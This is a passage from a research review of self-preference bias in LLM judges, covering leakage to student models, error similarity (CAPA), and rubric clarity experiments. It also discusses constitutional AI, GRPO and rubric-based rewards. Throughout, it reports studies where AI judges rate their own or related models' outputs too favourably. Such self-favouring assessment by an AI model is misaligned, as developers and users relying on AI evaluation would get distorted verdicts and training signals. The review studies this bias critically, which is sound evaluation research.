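The judges seemed unable to recognise answers from their students, the models trained on their outputs. When Li and colleagues asked them to pick their own student's answer from a pair, GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%. The answers did contain clues to their source, since a small text classifier trained on examples could tell the three students' answers apart with 82.4% accuracy.

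This suggests that the favour doesn't depend on recognition, as the shared-standard account predicts. But each judge was asked whether a model trained on its data had written the answer, and a judge could find a text familiar without drawing that conclusion. Asking the judges whether they had written the answers themselves would have been a better test.

The students may also have learned the judge's style but little of its standard for a good answer. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove one kind of feature at a time while keeping the content the same. For GPT-4o's and Gemini's students, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, 9.8% without the formatting and 11.2% without the wording. The score fell less for Llama's and Gemini's students, to 14.5% at the lowest.

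Another experiment also suggests that leakage comes from style. Li and colleagues trained students on a teacher's choices between pairs of existing answers instead of on the teacher's own answers. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students that imitated the teacher's answers. If leakage came from a shared standard, the score should have been higher, because choices should pass on the teacher's standard quite directly. But the students may just have learned less from choices than from full answers, so the result doesn't rule out a shared standard.

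A judge's standard can include a preference for a certain style, and then the two explanations overlap. The distinction depends on whether the judge prefers the style because it is the judge's own. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with identical content but different formatting. Four of five judges preferred the version with headings, bullet points and similar markup far more often than people did. On a scale where 0 means no preference, two Gemini models scored 0.76 and 0.72, while GPT-4o scored 0.10.

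If Gemini's student used more of this formatting than GPT-4o's student, Gemini would rate its student higher than GPT-4o would, and the leakage score would be positive. Gemini would also give the higher rating to a heavily formatted answer from a model it had never taught. Li and colleagues could separate a preference for formatting from favour towards Gemini's own student by adding a student whose teacher is unrelated to Gemini but formats its answers the same way.

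### Later tests

More recent studies have found little or no favour of this kind, although none repeated the original experiment. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) trained two small models to give dental hygiene advice, using data generated by Claude. If this biased Claude Sonnet 5.5 towards the models, its scores for them should have risen relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the training set grew from 1,000 examples to its full size. No measure showed this for both models. However, the comparison would miss any bias that the first 1,000 examples had already created, and those may be enough to teach a style.

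*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a more subjective task. A Gemma judge gave feedback from smaller Gemma models a win rate 3.8 points higher than other judges did. A Llama judge gave Llama models 2.6 points more than other judges did, but a Qwen judge gave Qwen models 2.8 points less.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 to judge explanations of how parts of a neural network work. On description quality, GPT-5.4 scored GPT's explanations 0.12 below Gemini's, and Gemini scored them 0.09 below, so neither judge favoured its own explanations more than the other judge did. On task accuracy, GPT-5.4 again scored GPT's explanations 0.12 below Gemini's, but Gemini scored them 0.23 below. Self-preference therefore appeared only on task accuracy, which sounds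 like the clearer measure, though with only two judges this could easily be chance.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Models can also resemble each other in what they get wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this similarity with multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will often agree just because they are both right, so their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement we would expect from two unrelated models with the same accuracy:

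CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

expected agreement = r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) / (k − 1)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the average probabilities the two models give to the right option, and k is the number of options. Observed agreement is the chance that the models pick the same option if each chooses according to its probabilities. In an example from the paper, two models answer two questions with two options each. Both models lean towards the first option each time, which is right for one question and wrong for the other. Their observed agreement is 0.61 and their expected agreement is about 0.51, so their CAPA is 0.21. A value of 0 means that two models agree no more than unrelated models do.

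Nine judges then marked written answers by up to 39 models to 8,707 questions as correct or incorrect, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, and it was generally weaker for larger judges. Among equally accurate models, those whose CAPA with the judge was 0.1 higher had 4 to 12 percentage points more of their answers marked correct, depending on the judge.

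Some of this favour may be deserved. The control used accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but the judges marked written answers. The instruction-trained Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models did better on written answers than their multiple-choice results suggest, and five of the nine judges came from those two families. For instance, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama scored 51% on multiple choice and Qwen2.5 7B scored 41%. Qwen2.5 7B's written answers were probably better than its multiple-choice score suggests.

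The rest of the favour doesn't require the judge to prefer any model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), when two models both got a four-option question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Kim and colleagues then simulated judges by using each judge's own answers as the answer key, so neither style nor authorship could affect the scores. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially models related to it, because shared mistakes counted as correct.

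Similarity of this kind can therefore produce favour without a shared standard of quality, even when the criterion is perfectly clear, so a more precise rubric wouldn't remove it. Goel and colleagues caution that they found only a correlation, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without making it worse. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) adds that models may agree because they reason independently, have seen the same leaked test questions, or share training methods, and that we can't tell which from agreement alone.

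Goel and colleagues also found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Panels of strong models may therefore give less reliable reference verdicts than their variety suggests.

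## Experiments that spell out or restructure the criteria

The most direct test of the vagueness hypothesis would have the same judges grade the same answers twice, first with a vague criterion and then with a clearer version of it. If vagueness increases self-preference, the judges should favor their own answers over other models' answers less the second time. No published experiment appears to have done this. Researchers have either changed the criteria without comparing how judges treat their own and others' answers, or made that comparison while changing several things at once.

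The medical study by Ansari and colleagues comes closest, because its eight judges ranked the same answers with five broad criteria and with none. The average bias was almost the same either way, and given the margin of error, the criteria probably reduced it by no more than about 0.15 places. The criteria may still have affected the rankings, since a judge put all eight answers in the same order with and without them only 16.1% of the time. However, two rankings under identical instructions might also differ.

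### Comparing answers of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 questions from AlpacaEval. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers to the same question counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375.

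Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models. The prompt only asked for the "higher quality response". The judge saw each pair in both orders, and a vote for its own answer counted only if it picked that answer both times. Yang and colleagues then subtracted a baseline, taken from pairs of equally good answers that other models had written:

bias = share of pairs where the judge picks its own answer both times − share of other pairs where it picks a given answer both times

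Seven of the models were poor judges. When one answer scored at least 2.5 points higher than another, they picked the better one less than 80% of the time. The table shows the other 13.

| Judge | Picks its own answer | Baseline | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 47.6% | 35.2% | +12.4 |
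| Grok 3 Mini | 49.9% | 39.9% | +10.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 50.4% | 41.5% | +9.0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 31.4% | 35.7% | −4.3 |
| Kimi Dev 72B | 12.5% | 24.2% | −11.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Hunyuan A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

The average bias of these 13 judges is only 2.8 points, and the average for all 20 is 1.7. "Higher quality" is about as vague as a criterion can be, so a vague criterion doesn't seem to be enough to make judges in general favour themselves. Chae and colleagues found something similar when judges scored story constraints without labels. In both studies individual judges varied widely, which is consistent with the shared-standard account.

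However, the individual figures may not measure favouritism, because the baseline doesn't remove the effect of a judge's general taste in style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Their formula counts every pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the possible pick. If the judge picks the same answer in both orders, one count is a hit and the other is a miss, whichever style it prefers. The baseline is therefore always half the share of pairs on which the judge's choice is stable. LongCat's baseline of 43.4% means only that its choice was stable on about 87% of pairs.

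A judge that writes long answers and prefers them would therefore get a high bias score, even if it favored other models' long answers just as much. LongCat's score would also be high if GPT-5 and Gemini rated its answers too low. Their scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the gap that counts as a tie. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality, and their groupings agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs. Yang and colleagues chose hard cases for this check, so the method is reasonable but not exact. Comparing LongCat's votes on its own answers with the other 19 judges' votes on them would show whether LongCat rates them unusually highly.

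The study also compares types of task. This comparison might have helped to test the hypothesis, because creative writing leaves more room for taste than explanation does, but the published results contradict each other. Gemma 3 27B's bias on text generation is −0.12 in one table and 0.117 in another. Qwen3 235B Thinking has a bias of at least 0.336 on each of the three main types of task, which together make up 86% of the questions, but only 0.124 overall.

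### Judging one dimension at a time

Yang and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias of the four judges with the highest scores: LongCat, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 3 12B. (Gemma 3 12B had narrowly failed the test of competence.) They prompted the judges to decide which response was better on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before making a final choice. The bias fell by 31.5% on average, and none of the four got worse. Asking judges to explain their reasoning before they chose didn't help, and sometimes increased the bias slightly.

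Most of the improvement came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 30.7 points to about 9. The bias of the other three judges must have fallen by an average of about 10% or 19%, depending on how Yang and colleagues calculated the overall figure. That is a drop of roughly 2 to 3.5 points, compared with a standard error of about 2.2 points for a single estimate. Yang and colleagues report that the reduction was statistically significant for all four judges. They did not test the new prompt on judges that marked their own answers down, so it is unknown whether it would move those judges' bias closer to zero or further away.

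The improvement could come from clearer criteria, from smaller decisions, or from the way the judge combines those decisions. It's hard to tell which, because the article describes the method in two incompatible ways. In the main text, the answer that wins on at least three of the five dimensions wins overall. But under the prompt in the appendix, the judge must make a final decision "based on overall quality" and output only a single letter. If the researchers used that prompt, the judge had no space to write down five smaller decisions, and there were no votes to count. Naming the dimensions would then be the most likely cause, although the prompt also includes the claim that the structure reduces bias and makes the comparison more objective, which could have had a separate effect.

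If they did count votes, the effect would depend on how the bias is spread across the dimensions. Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of favouring its own answer on each of the five dimensions, independently of the others. Its answer then has a 68% chance of winning at least three, so voting makes the bias worse. Now suppose the judge always rates its own answer as deeper, has a 50% chance of favouring it on each of the other four dimensions, and normally decides on depth alone. It would pick its own answer every time without voting, but only 69% of the time with it. Voting therefore reduces the bias when a judge gives too much weight to one quality, but can increase it when the judge slightly favours its own answer on every dimension.

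Splitting a judgment into smaller decisions may reduce self-preference less than it seems to. Pombal and colleagues found about as much self-preference when judges checked each criterion separately as when they gave an answer a single score.

The five dimensions in the new prompt are the same five that GPT-5 and Gemini had used to decide which answers were equally good. A judge that adopts them moves closer to the standard that defines a tie, so we would expect it to favour its own answers less. The shared-standard account predicts this drop when a judge has to use somebody else's definition. But we can't assume that five unrelated dimensions would reduce self-preference as much.

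The measured bias also falls if a judge becomes less consistent. Let c be the share of pairs on which the judge's choice is stable, and s the share of those stable choices that go to its own answer. If the judge is equally consistent on both kinds of pair, then:

bias = c × s − c ÷ 2 = c × (s − ½)

For LongCat, c is about 0.87 and s about 0.85. If the new prompt halved c, the bias would halve too, even if LongCat's stable choices favoured its own answers as often as before. Yang and colleagues checked that the judges could still recognise much better answers, but a judge can do that and still reverse its choice between answers of nearly equal quality.

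Four versions of the prompt would help separate the explanations. The first would ask only for the better answer, and the second would name the five dimensions but still ask for one decision. The third would ask for a written decision on each dimension, followed by a free overall choice. The fourth would replace that overall choice with a program's count of the five decisions. If the bias dropped mainly between the first and second versions, clearer criteria would be responsible for the drop.

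### Agreement on qualities, disagreement on winners

If judges disagree mostly about how much each quality matters, naming the qualities will still leave them much freedom in choosing a winner. The JudgeProfile study by Cao and colleagues tests whether they do, using 11,524 pairs of responses on which its 21 judges were divided, with at least a third of the judges who made a definite choice in the minority. On these pairs, two judges agreed on the winner 49.8% of the time and on individual qualities 84.3% of the time. In the full set of 50,013 pairs, the figures were 74.0% and 88.2%.

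Agreement on winners is low because of how the researchers selected the pairs. The more informative result is that agreement on qualities barely fell. Seven people showed the same pattern on 21 selected cases, agreeing on 57.6% of winners and 92.8% of qualities. The judges' figures, like the study's other agreement figures, probably overstate how much the judges agree.

This suggests that judges see roughly the same differences between responses but weigh them differently. A stricter test by Cao and colleagues supports this conclusion. When two judges had stable opinions on at least 20 of the same qualities and agreed on every one of them, they still picked different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 26% for pairs of judges in the full set.

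However, judges perceive some qualities differently. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed on which response was less harmful 91.5% of the time, but they agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time and on which had the more correct final answer only 66.0% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Factual accuracy and a correct final answer are among the qualities that best predict a judge's overall choice, so differences in perception probably explain a good part of the disagreement. Both are also fairly clear criteria, which fits the evidence from code and multiple-choice questions that judges often make mistakes even when they know exactly what to look for.

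Cao and colleagues also compared listing criteria for a judge with setting the weight of each criterion. For each of four judges and each source of data, they chose the six qualities that best predicted the reference labels, which were mostly human preferences. In one version, they gave the judge the six qualities as a rubric and let it decide. In the other, the judge assessed each quality separately, and a program combined the results using weights fitted to the labels. The table shows how often each version matched held-out labels.

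| Judge | No rubric | Six criteria listed | Six criteria with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 70.7% |

Listing the criteria raised accuracy by an average of 2.0 percentage points, and fitting the weights raised it by 3.8. The version with fitted weights also judged each quality separately, which may explain part of its gain. For Qwen3.5 27B, fitting the weights raised accuracy no more than listing the criteria did.

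The study does not show whether judges favoured their own responses, because it never compared those responses with other models' responses. If the shared-standard account is right, giving judges fixed weights for the criteria should reduce self-preference more than listing the criteria does. Repeating the experiment with the judges' own answers would test that.

### Clarifying contested wording

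Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clearer wording makes judges agree. They broke the rubrics of three datasets into 75 smaller criteria and had five judges apply them to a sample of texts. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the 23 criteria that the judges disagreed about most, after seeing the texts they disagreed on and the reasons they gave. As a control, it rewrote 23 other criteria in the same way.

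The table shows how much the judges agreed with one another (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and with people. The measure of agreement with people differs between datasets, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Dataset and comparison | Original rubric | Contested criteria rewritten | Other criteria rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries: between judges | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 |
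| News summaries: with people | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench: between judges | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 |
| HealthBench: with people | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| Conversations: between judges | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 |
| Conversations: with people | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

Rewriting the contested criteria brought the judges clearly closer together on news summaries, and rewriting other criteria did not. Some of the original disagreement must therefore have come from judges reading the wording differently. But the judges came no closer to the human experts. Han and Kim suggest that the editing model may give an ambiguous phrase a different meaning from the one the human raters had in mind.

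The effects on the other two datasets were too small to distinguish from chance after correction for multiple tests. HealthBench was a weak test because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the cases. Splitting a rubric into smaller criteria without rewriting them did not help either, and agreement between judges fell slightly, from 0.577 to 0.556 on news summaries and from 0.375 to 0.358 on HealthBench.

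Han and Kim did not compare judges' own outputs with other models'. Their result still matters for self-preference, because a clarified rubric can favour whichever model writes the way the editor had in mind. The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models. If Claude models had also written some of the texts, the clearer rubric could have increased both agreement and favour towards Claude.

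One error they found shows that a precise criterion can still confuse a judge. A response meets one HealthBench criterion only if it does not ask the user for more information. In a trial run, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response had asked follow-up questions and therefore failed, but then recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. In a study that counts undeserved passes, this kind of mistake looks like leniency.

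According to Han and Kim, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found that representative examples, added context and separate requests for each criterion tended to bring judges' ratings closer to people's, while more complex rubrics tended to move them further apart. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that agreement between judges and people rose from between 0.53 and 0.57 to between 0.72 and 0.76 when it replaced a three-level scale with yes or no, and concludes that partial credit introduces ambiguity. But much of that rise may come just from having fewer levels, because on the measure it uses, guessing at random between equally common ratings scores about 0.33 with three levels and 0.50 with two.

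### Taking a rubric apart

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* removed parts of the rubric while keeping the questions and answers the same. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, graded answers to 12 questions from Taiwanese national exams. They had the official answer and detailed criteria in the first condition, only the official answer where one existed in the second, and neither in the third.

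Removing the criteria made almost no difference to the reliability of the grades, which was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer. A reliability of 1 means that it doesn't matter which judge does the grading. Without the official answer, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. The judges could still tell good answers from bad ones on a maths problem, which they could solve themselves, but on questions that they could check only against the official answer, the spread between answers shrank to about a third.

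The judges therefore benefited more from information about the right answer than from a detailed description of each score. This makes experiments that replace a vague rubric with a detailed one harder to interpret, because the detailed rubric often contains facts as well as definitions. "Gives the correct dose" is less vague than "gives good advice", but "gives a dose of 500 mg" also supplies a fact the judge may have lacked. Self-preference could then fall because the judge no longer relies on its own wrong answer, even if reducing vagueness has no effect.

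The two models had also written the answers, but the study compares how they graded their own and each other's work only under the full rubric, where it finds no favouritism. The grading records for all three versions are public, so other researchers could calculate whether self-preference appears when the criteria or the official answer is missing. With two models and 12 questions, this analysis could detect only a large effect, but it would still be a more direct test than most published ones.

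### Who writes the rubric

The findings in humans led to the prediction that a rubric written by others would reduce self-preference more than one the judge writes itself. Several studies have compared the two kinds of rubric, but they measured accuracy or agreement with people, not self-preference.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of responses in which superficial features tend to mislead judges. For each pair, experts wrote a rubric of specific criteria based only on the user's instructions. On this benchmark, *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B picked the better response 55.2% of the time without a rubric, 59.0% with a rubric it had written itself, and 83.1% with the experts' rubric. GPT-5.4 did no better with its own rubric (60.3%) than without one (61.1%). On questions about safety, both models did worse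 with their own rubric than without one. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 60.0% to 48.8%, about chance, but reached 92.5% with the experts' rubric.

This resembles the 1989 finding that having people write down their own criteria made no difference. A judge's own rubric may just state the standard it would have used anyway. The benchmark probably exaggerates the difference, because Zhang and colleagues selected pairs that judges find hard. The experts' criteria and the correct verdicts may also reflect the same human view of what each user wanted.

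The experts' rubrics were also more specific than the models' own. Sun and colleagues describe the models' criteria as generic qualities, such as clarity and completeness, that fit almost any answer. The experts more often wrote criteria about whether an answer included a particular safety warning or dealt with a tempting counterexample. The improvement could therefore come from the change of author, the greater specificity, or both.

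Another experiment in the same paper suggests that who writes the criteria is not the main factor. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B thousands of pairs of responses, with the preferred one marked, and asked it for criteria that would tell the two apart. A training procedure then removed weak and repetitive criteria, weighted the rest, and learned which to use for each request. With these criteria, GPT-OSS-120B reached 82.8%, almost the same as with the experts' rubric. The judge wrote the criteria itself, but based them on outside preferences rather than its own idea of a good answer.

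This calls for a change to the prediction, because where a rubric's standard comes from may matter more than who writes it. In the example of judges J and K, J's rubric was unfair because it contained J's own weights. If J had to derive its criteria and weights from people's preferences instead, the rubric might be fair even though J wrote it. A rubric written by a person could also be unfair if that person copied J's suggestions.

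The choice of rubric can also change scores considerably. In *RubricRAG* (2026), scores based on model-written rubrics correlated at only 0.33 to 0.55 with scores based on human-written ones. The correlation was highest when the model first saw rubrics for similar questions, which again suggests that models write better criteria when they have an outside standard to work from.

One study did examine how a judge scores its own work under a rubric written by people. Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, collected feedback on programming students' answers, with 90 pieces from OpenAI's o1 model and 270 from nine teaching assistants. The researchers' five criteria were fairly specific and included identifying at least one flaw and not giving away the solution. The model still gave its own feedback higher scores than three human experts gave it.

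That suggests an independent rubric isn't enough to prevent self-preference, but a judge that scores everyone leniently would also give its own work higher scores than experts do. On average, the experts rated the model's feedback above the teaching assistants', so the high scores it gave itself were partly deserved. Chen, Haldar and colleagues didn't test a vaguer or model-written rubric for comparison, so their result can't show whether the human rubric reduced the bias.

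A proper test of the prediction would have two models, J and K, grade the same answers, including their own. They would use three equally specific rubrics, one written by J, one by K and one by people. If J's lead over K grew under J's rubric and shrank or reversed under K's, that would strongly support the shared-standard account. If J favoured itself equally under all three, we would have to explain the preference by recognition or repeated mistakes.

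## Broad principles in training pipelines

When developers train a model on a judge's verdicts, any bias in those verdicts can change the model. That model then writes the next set of answers, so a small bias could grow with each round. The criteria in this kind of training are often very broad, and sometimes the same model writes and judges the answers. If vague criteria do encourage self-preference, that bias could do more harm in training than in a ranking.

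### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced people's labels of harmful answers with feedback from a model that applies a short list of written principles, which they call a constitution. They worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Their method has two stages, and the first works as follows:

1. An assistant trained only to be helpful answers a prompt that is meant to elicit something harmful. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app.
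2. The same assistant criticises its answer according to a principle drawn at random from the constitution.
3. It rewrites the answer in light of the criticism, then repeats steps 2 and 3 with other principles.
4. The researchers fine-tune a model on the final versions.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a preference model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The fine-tuned model then writes many more answers, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the kind that score well. Bai and colleagues still relied on people to judge helpfulness.

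In the first stage, one model writes, critiques and revises the responses, so leniency towards its own work could leave faults in place. But the instructions leave little room for such leniency. In the wifi example, the model is told to "identify specific ways in which the assistant's last response is harmful", which doesn't invite it to approve the answer.

A recent result also suggests that models can criticise themselves fairly. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 re-examined earlier verdicts that were described either as its own or as another model's, and its accuracy differed by at most 0.8 percentage points between the two descriptions. But each verdict was either right or wrong, and checking that is easier than deciding whether an answer is ethical.

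### Favour that cancels out

In the second stage, both answers come from the same writer, so a judge that adds 0.1 to the score of everything that writer produces still chooses the same answer.

The same is true of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at each prompt:

advantage = (score of this attempt − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

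Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A bonus applied equally to every attempt raises the average score by the same amount, so it doesn't change any attempt's advantage. A judge that simply favours its own outputs over other models' therefore wouldn't distort training if all the attempts came from one model.

A judge's taste favours some attempts over others, so it doesn't cancel out. The earlier judge J gives thoroughness a weight of 0.7 and concision 0.3. Suppose J makes two attempts, one scoring 0.9 for thoroughness and 0.3 for concision, and the other scoring 0.7 and 0.5. With equal weights they tie at 0.60, but under a vague principle J can use its own weights and give them 0.72 and 0.64. Training would then make J even more thorough.

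An unrelated judge with the same taste would have the same effect, while judge K would push J towards concision. The particular risk of a model judging itself is that it may keep reinforcing its existing tendencies. This is an inference from the shared-standard account, and these training studies have not measured it.

### Rubrics as rewards

Rubrics can also supply the score directly. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe this as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without an answer key, and to reward good reasoning on tasks that have one.

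In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B in this way on medical and scientific questions. OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o first wrote a rubric for each question, guided by a reference answer. Qwen then answered each question 16 times, GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, and GRPO updated Qwen. For a question about a patient with dangerously acidic blood, one criterion was that the answer recommend about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over four hours.

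Gunjal and colleagues turned the rubrics into scores in two ways. In the explicit version, the judge gave a yes or no for each criterion, and a program calculated the weighted share of criteria that the answer met.

In the implicit version, the judge saw all the criteria, with labels such as "essential" or "optional", and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10. This left the judge more discretion but produced the best results overall.

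Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of generic criteria, such as that the response is concise, was less effective than a rubric for each question. They think the generic list missed what particular questions required. The writer and the judge came from different developers, so a broad standard can make training less effective without any self-preference. Including importance labels in the rubric mattered less. In a separate test on HealthBench, the trained model scored 37.2% with the labels and 38.8% without them.

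GPT-4o-mini also graded the final answers on HealthBench, so some of the improvement there could come from Qwen learning that judge's preferences. The models also improved on multiple-choice science questions, where those preferences should matter little.

### The case for broad principles

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how broad a constitution can be. They first wrote principles against five specific traits, such as a stated desire for power, then replaced them with nine versions of the idea that a model should do what is best for humanity. One version was "Which of these responses indicates a preference for avoiding any harm to humanity?"

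An assistant with 6.4 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers, and a model with 175 billion parameters chose between them. Preference models trained on these choices detected some of the unwanted traits nearly as well as a model trained specifically to detect them. They were weakest on a stated desire for self-identity, preferring the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. The largest preference model also learned to recognise ordinary harmful answers, although the broad principles didn't mention these explicitly. It recognised them better than a model trained on human feedback about helpfulness and harmlessness.

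Kundu and colleagues then used these preferences to train assistants. When they included human feedback on helpfulness, people found the assistant nearly as harmless as one trained with principles about specific harms. Without that feedback, the assistant became evasive.

These results show that a vague principle can be useful, at least when the judge is capable enough. The smaller preference models were much worse at detecting most of the traits. The experiment doesn't show whether the judge favoured answers from a related model. The judge and the assistant that wrote the answers were both Anthropic models, but both answers in each pair came from the same small assistant, so any uniform preference for its answers would have cancelled out.

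A broad principle can also cover cases nobody foresaw, where a narrow one can lead to absurd verdicts. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The Spec told models to try to prevent imminent harm, but to offer only generic safety advice. Judges therefore failed answers that explained how to perform CPR, even though CPR could have prevented the harm.

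The main objection to broad principles is that somebody has to decide what they mean. Kundu and colleagues' method leaves this to the model, which they call a potentially huge problem. They say the model's interpretation will depend on its training data and will probably vary by language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that any resulting bias could be hard to notice before a developer releases the model.

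Developers have since given a larger role to values and the reasons behind them. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a constitution that explains why Claude should act in certain ways, keeping firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. In October, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values and retired much of its detailed style guidance, while keeping firm boundaries. An explanation can make a principle less vague by showing its purpose, but both changes leave more to the model's judgement. The studies of disagreement below used earlier versions of these documents.

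### How often judges disagree about principles

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) tested 56 rules adapted from an earlier Anthropic constitution. Five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two, including the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85%.

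A single dissenting judge is enough to break a consensus, so these figures make the disagreement look worse than it is. If each judge independently departed from the usual verdict only 13% of the time, the five would fail to agree in half of the conversations. Even so, 85% is high, close to the 94% expected if the five judges tossed coins.

He et al. may have added to the disagreement among judges by rewriting the rules. The original rules were for choosing which of two responses better fitted a principle, while the new versions were for deciding whether a single response complied. A soup recipe, for example, shows no particular desire to benefit humanity, and judges could reasonably differ about whether it breaks a rule requiring that desire. On the five rules that He et al. examined more closely, telling judges how to interpret a rule, such as broadly or narrowly, generally reduced disagreement,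 but not every instruction helped with every rule.

Detailed documents also lead to disagreement between judges. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three judges apply the full Model Spec to 5,000 responses by OpenAI models to requests designed to set two values against each other. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

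In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the resulting curriculum because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out well-established theories made it less accurate. The two judges had the same facts but disagreed about what accuracy requires.

None of this is evidence of self-preference. The judges in the study by He and colleagues were not assessing their own replies. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, o3 judged responses from itself and related models and found problems in 35.5% of them, the lowest share of the three judges. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is unrelated to o3, found problems in almost as many (36.5%), and Claude's higher share (48.1%) could just mean that it was stricter on these cases. Zhang and colleagues would need the same judges' verdicts on other developers'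 responses to tell strictness from favouritism.

Ahmed and colleagues come closer to measuring self-preference. They had a model from each of three developers judge its own answers against its developer's published principles. Anthropic's model judged its answers compliant 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. Scores averaged over judges from all three developers were "not very different", which suggests that self-preference was small.

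However, each average included the developer's own judge. If that judge passed its own answers 9 points more often than the other two did, its pass rate would be only 6 points above the average. A judge that is strict with everyone could also favour its own answers and still give them an ordinary score.

*CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, controlled for strictness and the quality of each model's responses. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judged whether responses were unacceptable, and were modestly more lenient towards responses from their own model family. This is better evidence that models favour their own family when making a broad safety judgement, but it doesn't show whether a narrower criterion would have reduced that favouritism.

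Researchers also differ on whether developers should try to remove disagreement between judges. He et al. suggest rewriting rules until different judges interpret them the same way. Gur-Arieh et al. argue that a rule about humanity's benefit has several defensible interpretations, and that agreement between judges could be more troubling than disagreement because it would hide that a choice had been made between them.

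It is also unclear how this disagreement affects finished models. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) points out that outsiders don't know which version of a specification a developer used to train a particular model. The studies measure how judges interpret the documents, so any effect on training is an inference.

### Repeated self-refinement

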